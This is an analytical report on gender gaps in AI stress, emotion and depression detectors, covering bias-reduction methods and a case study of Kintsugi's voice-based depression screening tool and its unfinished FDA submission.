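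### Reading the pulse from video

Remote PPG avoids the dispute about expressions because its pulse measurement can be checked against a finger sensor. The software tracks the average colour of the facial skin from frame to frame, reduces the effects of lighting and movement, and looks for a rhythm that could be a heartbeat. Traditional methods use a fixed formula to combine the camera's colour channels, while newer ones use a neural network. A stress detector can then use the result much as it would the pulse from a watch.

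Bondarenko and colleagues list 25 public datasets in their audit of this technology. Eighteen include counts by gender, which total 280 women and 410 men. Men are the majority in 14 of those 18, and women make up only 27% of the participants in those 14. A network trained on one of these datasets usually learns mostly from men's faces.

There is much less evidence on whether the software is less accurate for women. The audit did not test any software, and it quotes only one comparison by gender, from an analysis by Nowara and colleagues. The average error was 4.49 beats per minute for women and 3.78 for men. The audit does not give the number of people behind these figures or a confidence interval.

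In the same analysis, the error differed far more by skin tone than by gender. It was 4.23 beats per minute for people with the five lighter skin types on a standard six-point scale and 13.58 for those with the darkest. This difference could produce a gender gap even if the method were equally accurate for women and men with the same skin tone. If the share of people with the darkest skin were eight percentage points higher among the women than among the men, the women's average error would be about 0.7 beats per minute higher, which is the whole reported gender difference. Ruling this out requires comparing women and men with similar skin tones.

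Bondarenko and colleagues suggest several physiological reasons for a gender difference but tested none of them. Blood vessels in the skin may differ between women and men, and hormones may change the signal over time. For example, women's resting body temperature is higher in the second half of the menstrual cycle. Men tend to have thicker facial skin and more facial hair, which weaken or block the colour signal.

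The last two reasons would make the software less accurate for men, yet the only measured gap is lower accuracy for women. Something else may outweigh them, such as make-up covering the skin or the shortage of women in the training data, or the gap may be due to chance.

As with watches, the error in heart rate variability can still be large when the error in heart rate is small. Most of the cameras in the audit recorded between 20 and 35 frames per second. At 30 frames per second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, which is about the size of the timing error that nearly doubled the measured variability in the earlier example. Software can estimate when a beat fell between two frames, but the estimate is less reliable when the colour signal is weak. Bondarenko and colleagues call for a separate analysis of errors by gender. For stress detection, this analysis should cover the timing of single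 beats as well as the average heart rate.

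## Ways to reduce a gap and what they cost

Some remedies for a gender gap change the training data, some change how the detector learns, and others adjust its outputs. A remedy that doesn't address the cause of the gap can leave the gap unchanged, or close it by making the detector worse for the group it worked well for.

### Recruiting and reweighting

The simplest remedy for having too few women in the training data is to record more of them. *EMO-Debias*, a comparison of 13 remedies for speech emotion recognition, gives an idea of how much this could help. Lin and colleagues removed training clips so that one gender dominated each emotion, for example men for anger and women for sadness. On MSP-Podcast, the typical sensitivity gap was 0.08 with equal numbers and 0.19 with 20 clips of one gender for each clip of the other. On CREMA-D, the same change raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.28.

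Overall F1 on MSP-Podcast hardly changed (0.41 with balanced data and 0.43 with the 20-to-1 skew), so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

Recruiting takes time and money. Reweighting is cheaper because it uses the existing recordings, making errors on the rarer group count for more during training. In the skewed MSP-Podcast data, it cut the gap from 0.19 back to 0.08, but F1 fell to 0.37. On CREMA-D, the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.17 with no loss in F1. But reweighting relies heavily on a few recordings. The skewed MSP-Podcast data had 235 clips of men expressing disgust and 11 of women, so each woman's clip would have to count about 21 times as much as a man's.

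Discarding clips from the larger group until the numbers match avoids these extreme weights, but when the ratio is 20 to 1, it removes about 90% of the data. It cut the gap to 0.09 on both datasets and lowered F1 from 0.43 to 0.35 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.65 to 0.60 on CREMA-D.

Reweighting does not always help. Zanna, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Reducing Multitask Learning on Mental Health Prediction*, applied it to a model that predicts hospital workers' anxiety from ECG recordings. The disparate impact ratio for gender was between 0.8 and 1.2, which they counted as unbiased, so they tested remedies on age, income, ethnicity and country of birth instead. Reweighting moved the ratio closer to 1 for income and country of birth but further from 1 for age and ethnicity. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to between 52.5% and 54.9%.

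### Giving recordings a different voice

Developers need to know each speaker's gender to reweight by gender, and many collections don't record it. *CO-VADA* describes a method that works without this information:

1. Train an emotion classifier briefly, so that it learns mainly the easiest patterns, which may include links between gender and emotion.
2. Within each emotion, split the clips into those the classifier finds easy and those it finds hard.
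3. Pair easy clips with hard ones at random, and use voice conversion software to give each easy clip the voice of the speaker in the hard one.
4. Add the converted clips to the originals and train a new classifier.

If most happy clips in the data are of women, the ones that are hard to classify will often be of men. The converted clips then include happy speech in men's voices, which makes gender a less useful clue to emotion.

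On CREMA-D, again with a deliberate skew of about 20 to 1, the sensitivity gap fell from 0.278 to 0.233, while F1 was almost unchanged (0.651 and 0.653). Most of the reduction came from the voice conversion itself, since pairing clips at random, without sorting them into easy and hard, already lowered the gap to 0.240. Sorting them lowered it by a further 0.007, which is smaller than the differences the team got by changing when the first classifier stopped training.

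The remaining gap is large. Lin and colleagues started from nearly the same figures on CREMA-D and reduced the gap to 0.17 by reweighting with gender labels. Like *CO-VADA*, they used the speech model WavLM for this result. With the same model, the best of the five methods they tested without gender labels left gaps of 0.21 on CREMA-D and 0.18 on MSP-Podcast. With another speech model, XLSR, the best method without gender labels left gaps of 0.17 and 0.13, compared with 0.14 and 0.07 for reweighting with gender labels. Collecting gender labels for the training data is therefore worth some effort, even if the finished product never asks for the user's gender. Voice conversion could also damage the emotional signal, since pitch and timbre carry both emotion and the speaker's identity.

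### Comparing people with themselves

More data may not help if women's and men's signals differ at rest and the software compares everyone with the same average. A personal baseline removes that difference:

adjusted reading = (reading − the person's average) ÷ the person's standard deviation

Suppose a woman's pulse averages 76 beats per minute and a man's 68, both with a standard deviation of 8. If the software subtracts each person's average and divides by their standard deviation, a reading of 84 becomes 1 for her and 2 for him, so it no longer treats her faster resting pulse as a sign of stress. Dividing by the standard deviation can also even out differences in how strongly people react, but only if the baseline period included some stress.

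Comparing each user's signals with their own baseline doesn't require the user's sex, and it works equally well for people outside the categories of male and female. But it needs earlier recordings of the user. It can also hide lasting stress, because someone who is tense throughout the baseline period will look normal afterwards.

Zanna and colleagues applied the same idea to their labels, counting an answer as anxious if it was above the participant's own average. Under this rule, women and men are likely to have similar shares of anxious answers even if one group is more anxious overall. This may be one reason Zanna and colleagues found no gender bias.

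### Personal models

A personal model goes further and learns each user's own stress pattern. *Fear Recognition for Women Using a Reduced Set of Physiological Signals* (Miranda, Canabal and colleagues, 2021) describes a fear detector built as a step towards a device that could call for help during an assault. The detector was developed with ECG, skin conductance and skin temperature recordings of 12 women from a public dataset. Models trained on a woman's own data were right 96% of the time on average, compared with 77% (ranging from 62% to 87%) for models trained on the other 11 women with each person's data normalised.

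Accuracy can be misleading here because some of the women rarely reported fear. One type of personal model was 95% accurate for one woman without detecting any of her fear. For the better models, the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity shows a similar pattern to accuracy, at 96% for personal models and 73% for unseen women.

Personal models don't always do better than general ones. In one earlier comparison reviewed in *Systematic Evaluation of Personalized Deep Learning Models for Affect Recognition* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), personal models detected stress more accurately than a general model. In another, they did better on a public dataset but not on the researchers' own. A compromise is to train a general model, then adjust it with a little data from each new user. In one study, this improved stress detection once the adjustment used more than 5% of a person's data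 on one dataset and more than 1% on another.

The main drawback of personal models is that every user has to supply labels. Someone who ignores the watch's questions gets a worse model, and if men answer less openly than women, their models will learn from less accurate labels. These comparisons measured average accuracy, not the gender gap, so it is still unclear whether personal models narrow it.

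### Separate models for women and men

A developer can also train one model on women and another on men. This makes sense if stress affects their signals differently, because the men's data can no longer obscure a pattern found mainly in women. The drawback is that each model has fewer people to learn from, and with WESAD the women's model would have only three.

The fear detector is a model of this kind. Miranda and colleagues left out the men in the dataset because, they argued, women and men respond differently. But their two tables of results cover only models trained on women, so the tables don't show whether leaving out the men helped. It is also unclear whether Hemakom's separate stress models helped, because the results for a model trained on everyone aren't broken down by sex.

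The review by Han and colleagues includes one direct test of training only on people of the same gender. This had little effect on the error when researchers predicted scores on a depression questionnaire from data about people's daily lives.

Separate models also require every user to state their sex or gender. Some users will refuse, and both models may work poorly for someone who is non-binary or taking hormones. A single model that takes sex as an optional input can train on all the data and still learn a difference between the sexes if there is one.

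### Training that hides gender

Adversarial training is meant to stop a detector from using gender as a clue by making the speaker's gender harder to infer from the detector's internal features. Upadhyay and colleagues used it as part of their method for Mandarin speech. Developers need gender labels for the training data but not for users.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, applied adversarial training to the detection of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They used 275 recorded interviews, cut into segments of about ten seconds. Their main result is a gain of 13.29 points in F1, averaged over depressed and non-depressed speech. This is a gain in overall performance, although Shelke and colleagues cite gains of this size as evidence that adversarial training reduces gender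 bias. The table shows the gender gap, calculated as men's average F1 minus women's, in percentage points.

| Speech model | Depression, before | Depression, after | PTSD, before | PTSD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | −1.9 | 1.8 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| HuBERT | 12.9 | 11.1 | 22.6 | 20.5 |
| WavLM | 16.6 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 12.0 |

The gap narrowed substantially in only one of the six cases, PTSD with WavLM. For depression, it hardly changed in size. A plot of wav2vec 2.0's features shows women's and men's speech more mixed together after training, but this doesn't guarantee equal errors for women and men.

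Even the 13-point gain is doubtful. It comes from HuBERT, whose F1 for depressed speech after training is 58.2% overall but 33.7% for men and 48.6% for women. The overall figure should lie between the other two if all three were calculated from the same predictions. The detectors are also weak. In the test data, 74% of the women's segments came from depressed speakers, so labeling every segment "depressed" would give an F1 of 85% for women. The best model reached 64%. Judging by the average number of segments per interview, the test included only about a dozen women.

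*EMO-Debias* reports that adversarial training widened the sensitivity gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.19 to 0.52, although the detector flagged each emotion at more similar rates for women and men. Lin and colleagues suggest that this happened because removing gender information disrupted the relationships between emotions that occur together.

The large F1 gap reported on CREMA-D after adversarial training could also be a calculation error. Overall F1 was 0.64 and the typical gap between women and men was 0.66. If both genders contribute about equally, one would need an F1 of about 0.97 and the other 0.31, even though the best overall F1 in the comparison was 0.68. Upadhyay and colleagues did narrow the gap with their method, so it is too early to dismiss the approach.

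Zanna and colleagues tried another way to hide a person's background. They trained a network to predict both anxiety and one attribute, such as ethnicity, saved 20 versions during training, and chose the one that was much less certain about the attribute than about anxiety. Every fairness measure became perfect, with a disparate impact ratio of 1 and no difference in error rates. When the attribute was ethnicity, however, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 43.4%, and F1 fell to 0.303. A program that gave everyone the same answer would get the same scores if that answer were right 43.4% of the time.

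### Subtracting the effect of gender

If depression is more common among women in the training data, a detector can learn to start from a higher estimate for every woman. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, tried to measure that head start and remove it. They trained one network to predict depression from gender alone and another from gender and voice together. For each new person, the software combines the two predictions and then subtracts what it would have predicted from gender without hearing the voice:

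corrected score = score from gender and voice − score from gender with the voice left blank

In the training interviews, 38% of the women and 24% of the men were depressed. The test set had 47 people, and the rates were nearly equal, with seven depressed people of each gender. The published scores can be converted back into numbers of people for the two detectors Hu and colleagues tested:

| | Detector 1, before | Detector 1, after | Detector 2, before | Detector 2, after |
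|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women detected | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Depressed men detected | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Other women flagged | 6 of 17 | 3 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Other men flagged | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

As intended, the method flagged fewer women and more men, and the difference in sensitivity shrank for both detectors. But the first detector still found only seven of the 14 depressed people, because it found two more men and two fewer women. Overall accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.2%, a gain of one correct answer.

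The correction also went too far. The first detector flagged women 2.6 times as often as men before it and 0.72 times as often afterwards, although depression was about equally common in both groups. With so few people, this could be due to chance. In a clinic where more of the female patients really are depressed, the correction would also make the detector less accurate. The software needs each patient's gender to make the correction, and the paper provides only for women and men.

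### Penalising unequal errors

A fairness penalty, like the one Pang and colleagues used, makes training count unequal errors as well as wrong answers. In their speech-only tests, it narrowed the average gap by only 0.6 points more than ordinary training did. In *EMO-Debias*, a penalty on differences in sensitivity and false positive rate also had a modest effect, reducing the sensitivity gap from 0.19 to 0.17 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.28 to 0.27 on CREMA-D.

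FairM2S, Shelke and colleagues' method for detecting stress in video and voice, combines a penalty with two further steps. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model on many small practice tasks so that it can adapt to a new task from a few labelled examples. In each task, the model adapts to one, three or five examples per class, and its errors on other people are then used to improve the starting point for the next task.

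The fairness penalty applies during adaptation. It is based on the equalised odds gap but uses average predicted probabilities instead of counts of flagged people, because a small change in the model usually leaves the counts unchanged and so gives training no direction to follow. For example, suppose the average predicted probability of stress is 0.60 for stressed women and 0.75 for stressed men, and 0.35 for calm women and 0.30 for calm men:

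fairness loss = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.75| + |0.35 − 0.30|) = 0.10

The total loss is a weighted sum of this penalty, the ordinary prediction error and two terms that stabilise learning from few examples. One keeps the average scores of stressed and calm people apart, and the other discourages overconfident predictions.

FairM2S had the smallest gap of all the methods in three settings, and two of these used one example per class. In those two, the penalty can't compare women and men during adaptation, because the only stressed example comes from either a woman or a man. The small gaps there must come from the earlier training or from chance.

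The other two steps act on the gradient, a list of numbers used in training to adjust each of the model's weights. In gradient masking, a small extra network multiplies each number by a factor between −1 and 1 to try to weaken changes that would make the model less fair.

Projection then removes the part of the change that would help one gender more than the other. Suppose the model has two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for men's errors and (1, 1) for women's. The difference is (2, 0), so changing the first weight would help men more. If the masked gradient is (2, 1), projection turns it into (0, 1):

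fair gradient = masked gradient − (its component along the difference between the groups)

A small step in this direction reduces women's and men's errors on that task by the same amount, so it prevents the gap from growing but does not close an existing one. It also leaves out changes that would have helped both groups, such as the change to the first weight.

The table compares the results with always answering "stressed" and with the smallest gap among the five other methods the team tested.

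| Dataset | Examples per class | Accuracy, FairM2S | Accuracy, always "stressed" | Sensitivity gap, FairM2S | Smallest gap, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVSD | 1 | 61.5% | 51.6% | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| SAVSD | 3 | 60.3% | 51.6% | 0.429 | 0.043 |
| SAVSD | 5 | 60.3% | 51.6% | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| StressID | 1 | 78.1% | 69.8% | 0.062 | 0.008 |
| StressID | 3 | 78.1% | 69.8% | 0.104 | 0.066 |
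| StressID | 5 | 75.0% | 69.8% | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| AVD | 1 | 64.3% | 54.5% | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| AVD | 3 | 64.3% | 54.5% | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| AVD | 5 | 67.9% | 54.5% | 0.100 | 0.060 |

FairM2S was the most accurate of the six methods in all nine settings. Several methods with smaller gaps were barely better than guessing, so FairM2S often had the best combination of accuracy and fairness. But it had the smallest gap in only three settings, and on SAVSD with three examples per class, its gap of 0.429 was the largest of the six. Shelke and colleagues nevertheless describe its gains in accuracy and fairness as consistent.

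FairM2S's headline accuracy of 78.1% on StressID is about eight points higher than always answering "stressed". The published averages fit a test set of 16 people, including eight stressed men and three stressed women. On that test set, FairM2S would have classified 12 people correctly in one run and 13 in another, only one or two more than always answering "stressed". Shelke and colleagues say they ran each configuration five times, but the averages and spreads for FairM2S fit two runs. On SAVSD with three examples, those two runs would have had gaps of about 0.19 and 0.67.

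The team also reports that removing any one component reduced accuracy or fairness. On test sets this small, such differences are weak evidence of which component matters. FairM2S requires gender labels for the training data and for the examples it adapts to.

### Separate thresholds

Changing the threshold for one group doesn't require retraining. In the earlier example, where women's scores were 5 points lower than men's, a threshold of 45 for women and 50 for men gives both groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

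If the detector is worse at separating stressed from calm women, the same remedy causes more false alarms. In the earlier example of 400 people, it detected 80% of stressed men and 65% of stressed women. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold for women could raise their detection rate to 80%, but false alarms among calm women would rise from 30% to about 47%.

Pfeifer, Vhaduri and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Mitigating Sex Bias in Pilot Trainees' Stress and Fatigue Modeling*, tested separate thresholds on students. Their model uses age, sex and answers to questionnaires about stress, sleep and fatigue to predict whether a student is training as a pilot. It uses no sensor readings and, despite the paper's title, doesn't detect stress. After exclusions, the data covered 28 trainee pilots, nine of them women, and 20 other students, 14 of them women.

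Pfeifer and colleagues' model initially classified 36% of the women and 74% of the men as pilots. The team then chose thresholds to equalise these rates, which brought them to 46% and 44%. Because most of the men were pilots and most of the women were not, equal rates would make even an otherwise perfect model wrong about a fifth of the time in the team's samples, which had equal numbers of pilots and other students. The team doesn't report accuracy.

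Thresholds chosen to equalise error rates make more sense here. They cut the share of female pilots the model missed from 20% to 3%, while the share of male pilots it missed rose from 3.8% to 4.3%. The larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate fell from 18 to 8 percentage points. The reported significance is based on 30 repetitions with the same 48 students, so it is weak evidence of how the thresholds would work for new students.

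Shelke and colleagues cite a study of 132 people in which adjusting thresholds after training improved fairness and lowered F1 only slightly. Using a separate threshold for each gender means the detector needs the user's sex or gender every time it runs. Setting those thresholds reliably also takes data from enough people of each gender, with and without the condition.

### Fairer to groups, less fair to individuals

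A system can treat women and men equally as groups and still give similar people different results. Two women who speak in nearly the same way could get different results because a correction for the gender gap moved only one of them across the decision threshold.

Chien and Lee measured this in speech emotion recognition experiments on how women and men perceive emotion. They balanced the groups of people who rated the clips, not the speakers. They measured individual fairness with a consistency score based on each clip's 20 nearest neighbours. They then removed information about the raters' gender from a growing share of the clips on which women and men disagreed.

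Correcting by gender treats many dissimilar people as if they were alike. Consistency tended to fall as group fairness improved, most clearly once the share exceeded 70%. The loss was generally below 4% on IEMOCAP but reached about 20% on BIIC-Podcast. Chien and Lee attribute the larger loss to the greater variety among BIIC-Podcast's many raters.

The conflict may be limited to some recordings. *Only Subsets Matters* (2026) describes a two-stage method that first reduces bias by the speaker's gender and then adjusts the answers to be more consistent across similar clips. Most clips benefited from using both stages. A small group of clips with unusual emotion ratings and highly variable sound remained hard to classify fairly, and these came disproportionately from particular speakers. Developers should therefore check whether a remedy makes the detector much worse for a few people, even if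 the averages for women and men improve.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice should start with the errors and scores for each gender, measured on people the detector has not seen. A developer can then look for the first row in this table that fits:

| Finding | Remedy to try first | Is the user's sex or gender needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for the gap is too wide to tell | Test more people before changing the detector | No |
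| The gap appears with only one type of label | Check and correct those labels | No |
| AUROC is similar, but one group's scores are shifted | Personal baseline, or separate thresholds if there are no earlier recordings | Only for separate thresholds |
| AUROC is lower for a group with few people in the training data | Recruit more of them, and reweight until then | No |
| Stress or an emotion is more common in one gender in the training data only | Balance each combination of gender and label | No |
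| AUROC is still lower after balancing the data | Check the sensor, then try another signal or personal models | No |

Separate models for women and men are worth trying in the last case if there are enough people of each gender to train and test both. The evidence for adversarial training and fairness penalties is less consistent, so a developer should compare them with ordinary retraining on the same data.

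Whatever the remedy, the developer should test it on new people and report sensitivity and specificity for each gender before and after. If the gap closed only because results got worse for the better-served group, the developer should reject the remedy and look for one that helps the other group.

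## Use in mental health care

A doctor could use a detector to decide which patients to ask about mental illness. The most informative test of how such a tool performs for women and men used a product that analyzes the voice for signs of depression.

### A depression test based on 25 seconds of speech

Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested software from Kintsugi, a Californian start-up. Three of the five authors worked for the company and held equity in it. The team recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them five dollars each. Participants recorded an answer of at least 25 seconds to the question "How was your day?" on their own phone or computer. They also filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 each. A total of 10 or more out of 27 counted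 as moderate to severe depression.

Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained after the team removed those who were ineligible or sent unusable audio. The team used 10,442 for training and 4,456 for testing. The test group was 69.4% women and 27.9% men, even though the team had run extra advertisements with pictures of men.

The software scores the sound of the speech from 0 to 1, without using the words. A score above 0.563 means "signs of depression detected", and one below 0.445 means "not detected". About a fifth of the test group, 920 people, scored in between, and the software recommended further evaluation for them. The accuracy figures exclude these people. Since they are the hardest cases, the figures are higher than they would be if the software classified everyone.

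| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 74.0% (71.4 to 76.5) | 59.3% (54.0 to 64.4) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 68.9% (66.2 to 71.4) | 83.9% (80.8 to 86.7) |

Chance does not plausibly explain gaps this large. Judging by the widths of their intervals, the sensitivities come from roughly 1,150 depressed women and 350 depressed men. The gaps in sensitivity and specificity are both 15 percentage points, with intervals of about 9 to 20 for sensitivity and 11 to 19 for specificity.

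The PHQ-9 relies on people's own answers, so some men may have hidden their symptoms, but that alone would not produce this pattern. A depressed man who hid his symptoms would count as healthy, and as a false alarm if the software flagged him. Hidden cases would therefore tend to lower the measured specificity for men, but it was much higher than for women. Concealment could still matter because the figures don't show hidden cases that the software also missed.

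### What this means for 1,000 women and 1,000 men

Suppose a clinic uses the software on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 20% of each are depressed. If everyone gets a definite result, the published rates lead to these numbers:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 148 | 119 |
| Depressed but missed | 52 | 81 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 249 | 129 |
| Not depressed and not flagged | 551 | 671 |

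The software misses 29 more men than women and wrongly flags 120 more women than men. Alerts are correct for 37% of the women and 48% of the men who receive them. In the study, 69% of alerts were correct, but about 45% of the participants were depressed, far more than in most clinics.

These counts depend on the assumed 20% rate of depression. If only 10% of the men were depressed, the software would miss about 41 of them, fewer than the 52 women, although it would still be more likely to miss a depressed man than a depressed woman. A clinic that only counted missed cases could then conclude that the software worked worse for women.

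Some patients would also get no definite result. If that happened to a fifth of every group, the software would detect 118 of the 200 depressed women and 95 of the 200 depressed men. It would miss 42 women and 65 men, and leave 40 of each for the clinician to assess. Mazur and colleagues don't report uncertain results by gender, so they could be more common in one gender than the other.

### A worse detector for men, or the wrong threshold?

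Mazur and colleagues suggest that the software was trained on too few men and may need to get better at recognizing signs of depression in them. Citing Bailey and Plumbley (2020), *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, they also suggest that algorithms may associate a masculine voice with a lower risk of depression. Recording more men would help with the first problem, while lowering the threshold for flagging depression in men could be enough to correct the second.

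The published rates better fit the second explanation, that men's scores are shifted down. The software flags men less often than women, both among people with depression and among those without, as such a shift would cause. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 142.9% for women and 143.2% for men, compared with 100% for random flagging and 200% for perfect software. If the software were much worse at telling depressed men from other men, the men's total should be lower.

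The software could have learned such a shift from the data. Based on the intervals, about 48% of the women and 37% of the men with a definite result were depressed, so a model that used gender as a predictor would start from a higher score for women.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold for men could raise their sensitivity to 74%. False alarms among men who are not depressed would then rise from 16% to about 28%, slightly below the women's 31%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

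This is still an inference from four percentages. Chance could make the two totals differ by about 7 points in either direction, and leaving out the uncertain results may have affected one gender more than the other. Confirming it would require every participant's score, PHQ-9 total and gender, including those of the 920 without a definite result. If the threshold is the problem, the AUROC should be about the same for women and men, and men should score lower than women with the same PHQ-9 total.

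Kintsugi has released data of this kind, but for a later version of the software. Its *dam-dataset* lists the model's score, the questionnaire answers and the speaker's gender for 8,113 recordings in a validation set and 7,034 in a test set. About 41% of the speakers are men. Anyone could calculate the AUROC for each gender, choose thresholds on the validation set and check them on the test set. Some people made more than one recording, so the confidence intervals should be calculated by person rather than by recording. The results would apply to the newer model and would only suggest what went wrong in the older one.

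### What became of Kintsugi

Kintsugi wanted clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the De Novo pathway, a route for low-risk medical devices with no equivalent on the market. The company's slides on the FDA's website, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, list one meeting with the agency each year from 2022 to 2025. They also describe another study, which compared the software with a clinician's structured diagnostic interview, a better standard than the PHQ-9. The slides include no results by gender. They list an "indeterminate rate" of 35%, so the newer software may have left even more patients without an answer.

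Kintsugi shut down before the FDA made a decision on its software. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. According to *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Innolitics, it had spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed the De Novo request. The slides refer to a "De Novo submission", but the two later accounts agree that the process was unfinished. The FDA therefore neither cleared the software nor, as far as these accounts show, rejected it. In the company's farewell letter, founder Grace Chang wrote that Kintsugi had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could give the impression that the software was cleared.

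An article on an app maker's website, *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026), cites the FDA as saying that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices it has authorised is for mental health use. Moen points out, however, that the agency's own list includes six aids for diagnosing autism.

Kintsugi's model is still available because the company published it for anyone to download. *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* describes a system built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and trained and tested on recordings of about 35,000 people. The system produces one score for depression and one for anxiety. Users choose the thresholds, including how many results to leave uncertain. The company's sample code sets the same thresholds for everyone, so a user who copies it would not notice a difference between women and men.

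Another developer has published a smaller version for personal devices, called *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*. A clinic could therefore use the model in a product with a different name. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed records of training and testing that regulators expect. Cummins thought companies would more likely use the model as a starting point and add their own data and tests. A gender gap measured in the original model might not apply to the resulting products.

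### Other depression detectors

Research on other detectors doesn't show that bias consistently favors either gender. Much of it uses DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews in which a larger share of the women than of the men are depressed.

Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt an existing model that detects depression from voice and tested it on 35 people from DAIC-WOZ, including seven depressed women and five depressed men. The model used mel-spectrograms, which show how the energy in a voice is spread across frequencies over time. Its F1 score for depression was 0.62 for women and 0.28 for men. Depression was only slightly more common among the women tested, so prevalence explains little of the difference in scores.

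To test whether the detector used gender as a clue, Bailey and Plumbley retrained it on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed women and men. Its F1 for depressed women fell to 0.40, while its F1 for depressed men hardly changed, at 0.26. The more likely reason for the drop is that the original detector had gained some of its apparent skill by associating depression with women. Losing training data probably wasn't the main cause. The original version already used equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed interviews, so balancing by gender reduced the total only from about 62 to 56.

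A second detector, which learned directly from the sound wave, had a smaller gap in most versions. After balancing, all four versions did better for depressed men than for depressed women. But the test included only five depressed men, so recognising one more would raise the sensitivity for men by 20 percentage points, and neither the original gap nor its reversal is reliable.

Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, used recordings of 107 people from the same collection to detect depression. Using all 88 voice features, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 53% for women and 50% for men, about what guessing would achieve. It labelled one woman and one man as depressed, although 17 women and 14 men were.

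Balanced accuracy was higher for men when the detectors used the 20 or 60 features most closely linked to depression, and higher for women when they used 30 or 88. After adversarial training to hide gender, the detectors worked better but labelled too many men as depressed, the opposite of Kintsugi's error. This bias was significant in 10 of 13 versions. Yang and colleagues also found that 11 of the 20 features most useful for detecting depression differed significantly between women and men. Four of the top five were measures of pitch, so it is hard to remove gender from such a detector without also removing evidence of depression.

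The same paper includes a small study of anxiety in 14 women and 16 men giving speeches. The software's error was larger for women (7.5%) than for men (5.1%), but it had hardly learned to recognise anxiety. Average self-reported anxiety in six groups by gender and ethnicity ranged from 42 to 57 points, while the software's average estimates all lay between 50 and 52.

Junias and colleagues used transcripts of the DAIC-WOZ interviews to compare GPT-4o-mini with Mental-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text about mental health. GPT-4o-mini was given a few labelled interviews as examples before it classified the rest. The false positive rates below are approximate, calculated from the sensitivity and balanced accuracy they report.

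| Model | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | 53% | 39% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 81% | 74% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples and an instruction to be fair | 76% | 76% | 22% | 38% |

The last version received a perfect fairness score of 1.00 because the score compared only sensitivity between men and women. But it wrongly flagged about 38% of the men who were not depressed, compared with 22% of the women who were not depressed. A clinic that looked only at the fairness score would miss this higher rate of false alarms among men. The sensitivities are also uncertain by many percentage points because the dataset includes only 19 depressed men. Newer language models may behave differently.

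Before correction, both voice detectors that Hu and colleagues tested flagged women more often than men, as Kintsugi's does. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* found no major effect of sex on overall error, but its predictions of one symptom were less accurate for men. A clinic therefore can't infer the direction of a product's gender gap from the type of signal it uses or from another product's results.

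### Which harms have researchers observed?

Researchers have observed errors in tests, but the studies here did not follow patients to see how the errors affected them. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (Cho, 2026) reviews several kinds of harm, and the evidence for them varies widely.

The best-documented error is missed illness. Kintsugi's software missed more depressed men than women, but other detectors miss more women. Cho cites models for detecting anorexia from social media posts that missed women many times more often than men, because they misclassified warning signs as an ordinary interest in dieting. Cho also cites a study by Park, Arunachalam and colleagues, in which software that assessed mental health from mobile phone data was right for 87% of men and 71% of women. That sample was small, and rebalancing the data reduced the gap to under two percentage points.

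Mazur and colleagues argue that missed cases carry little risk because their depression detection tool only supplements a clinician's judgement. By an estimate they cite, doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits, so even a tool that detects 59% of depressed men could find many who would otherwise go unnoticed. This argument holds if a negative result doesn't change what the doctor does. But if a doctor takes "not detected" as a reason not to ask about depression, the tool could leave a depressed patient worse off than no screening, and this would happen to men more often than to women.

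The corresponding harm for women is needless referral. The study documents the false alarms, but it does not show whether they would lead to unnecessary appointments, worry or a misleading note in the medical record. A clinic could prevent most of this harm by giving the PHQ-9 to everyone the software flags, which in the example means 397 women and 248 men. By the study's standard, the questionnaire would clear all 249 women and 129 men who were wrongly flagged. It would not help the 52 women and 81 men the software missed, because they would not receive it.

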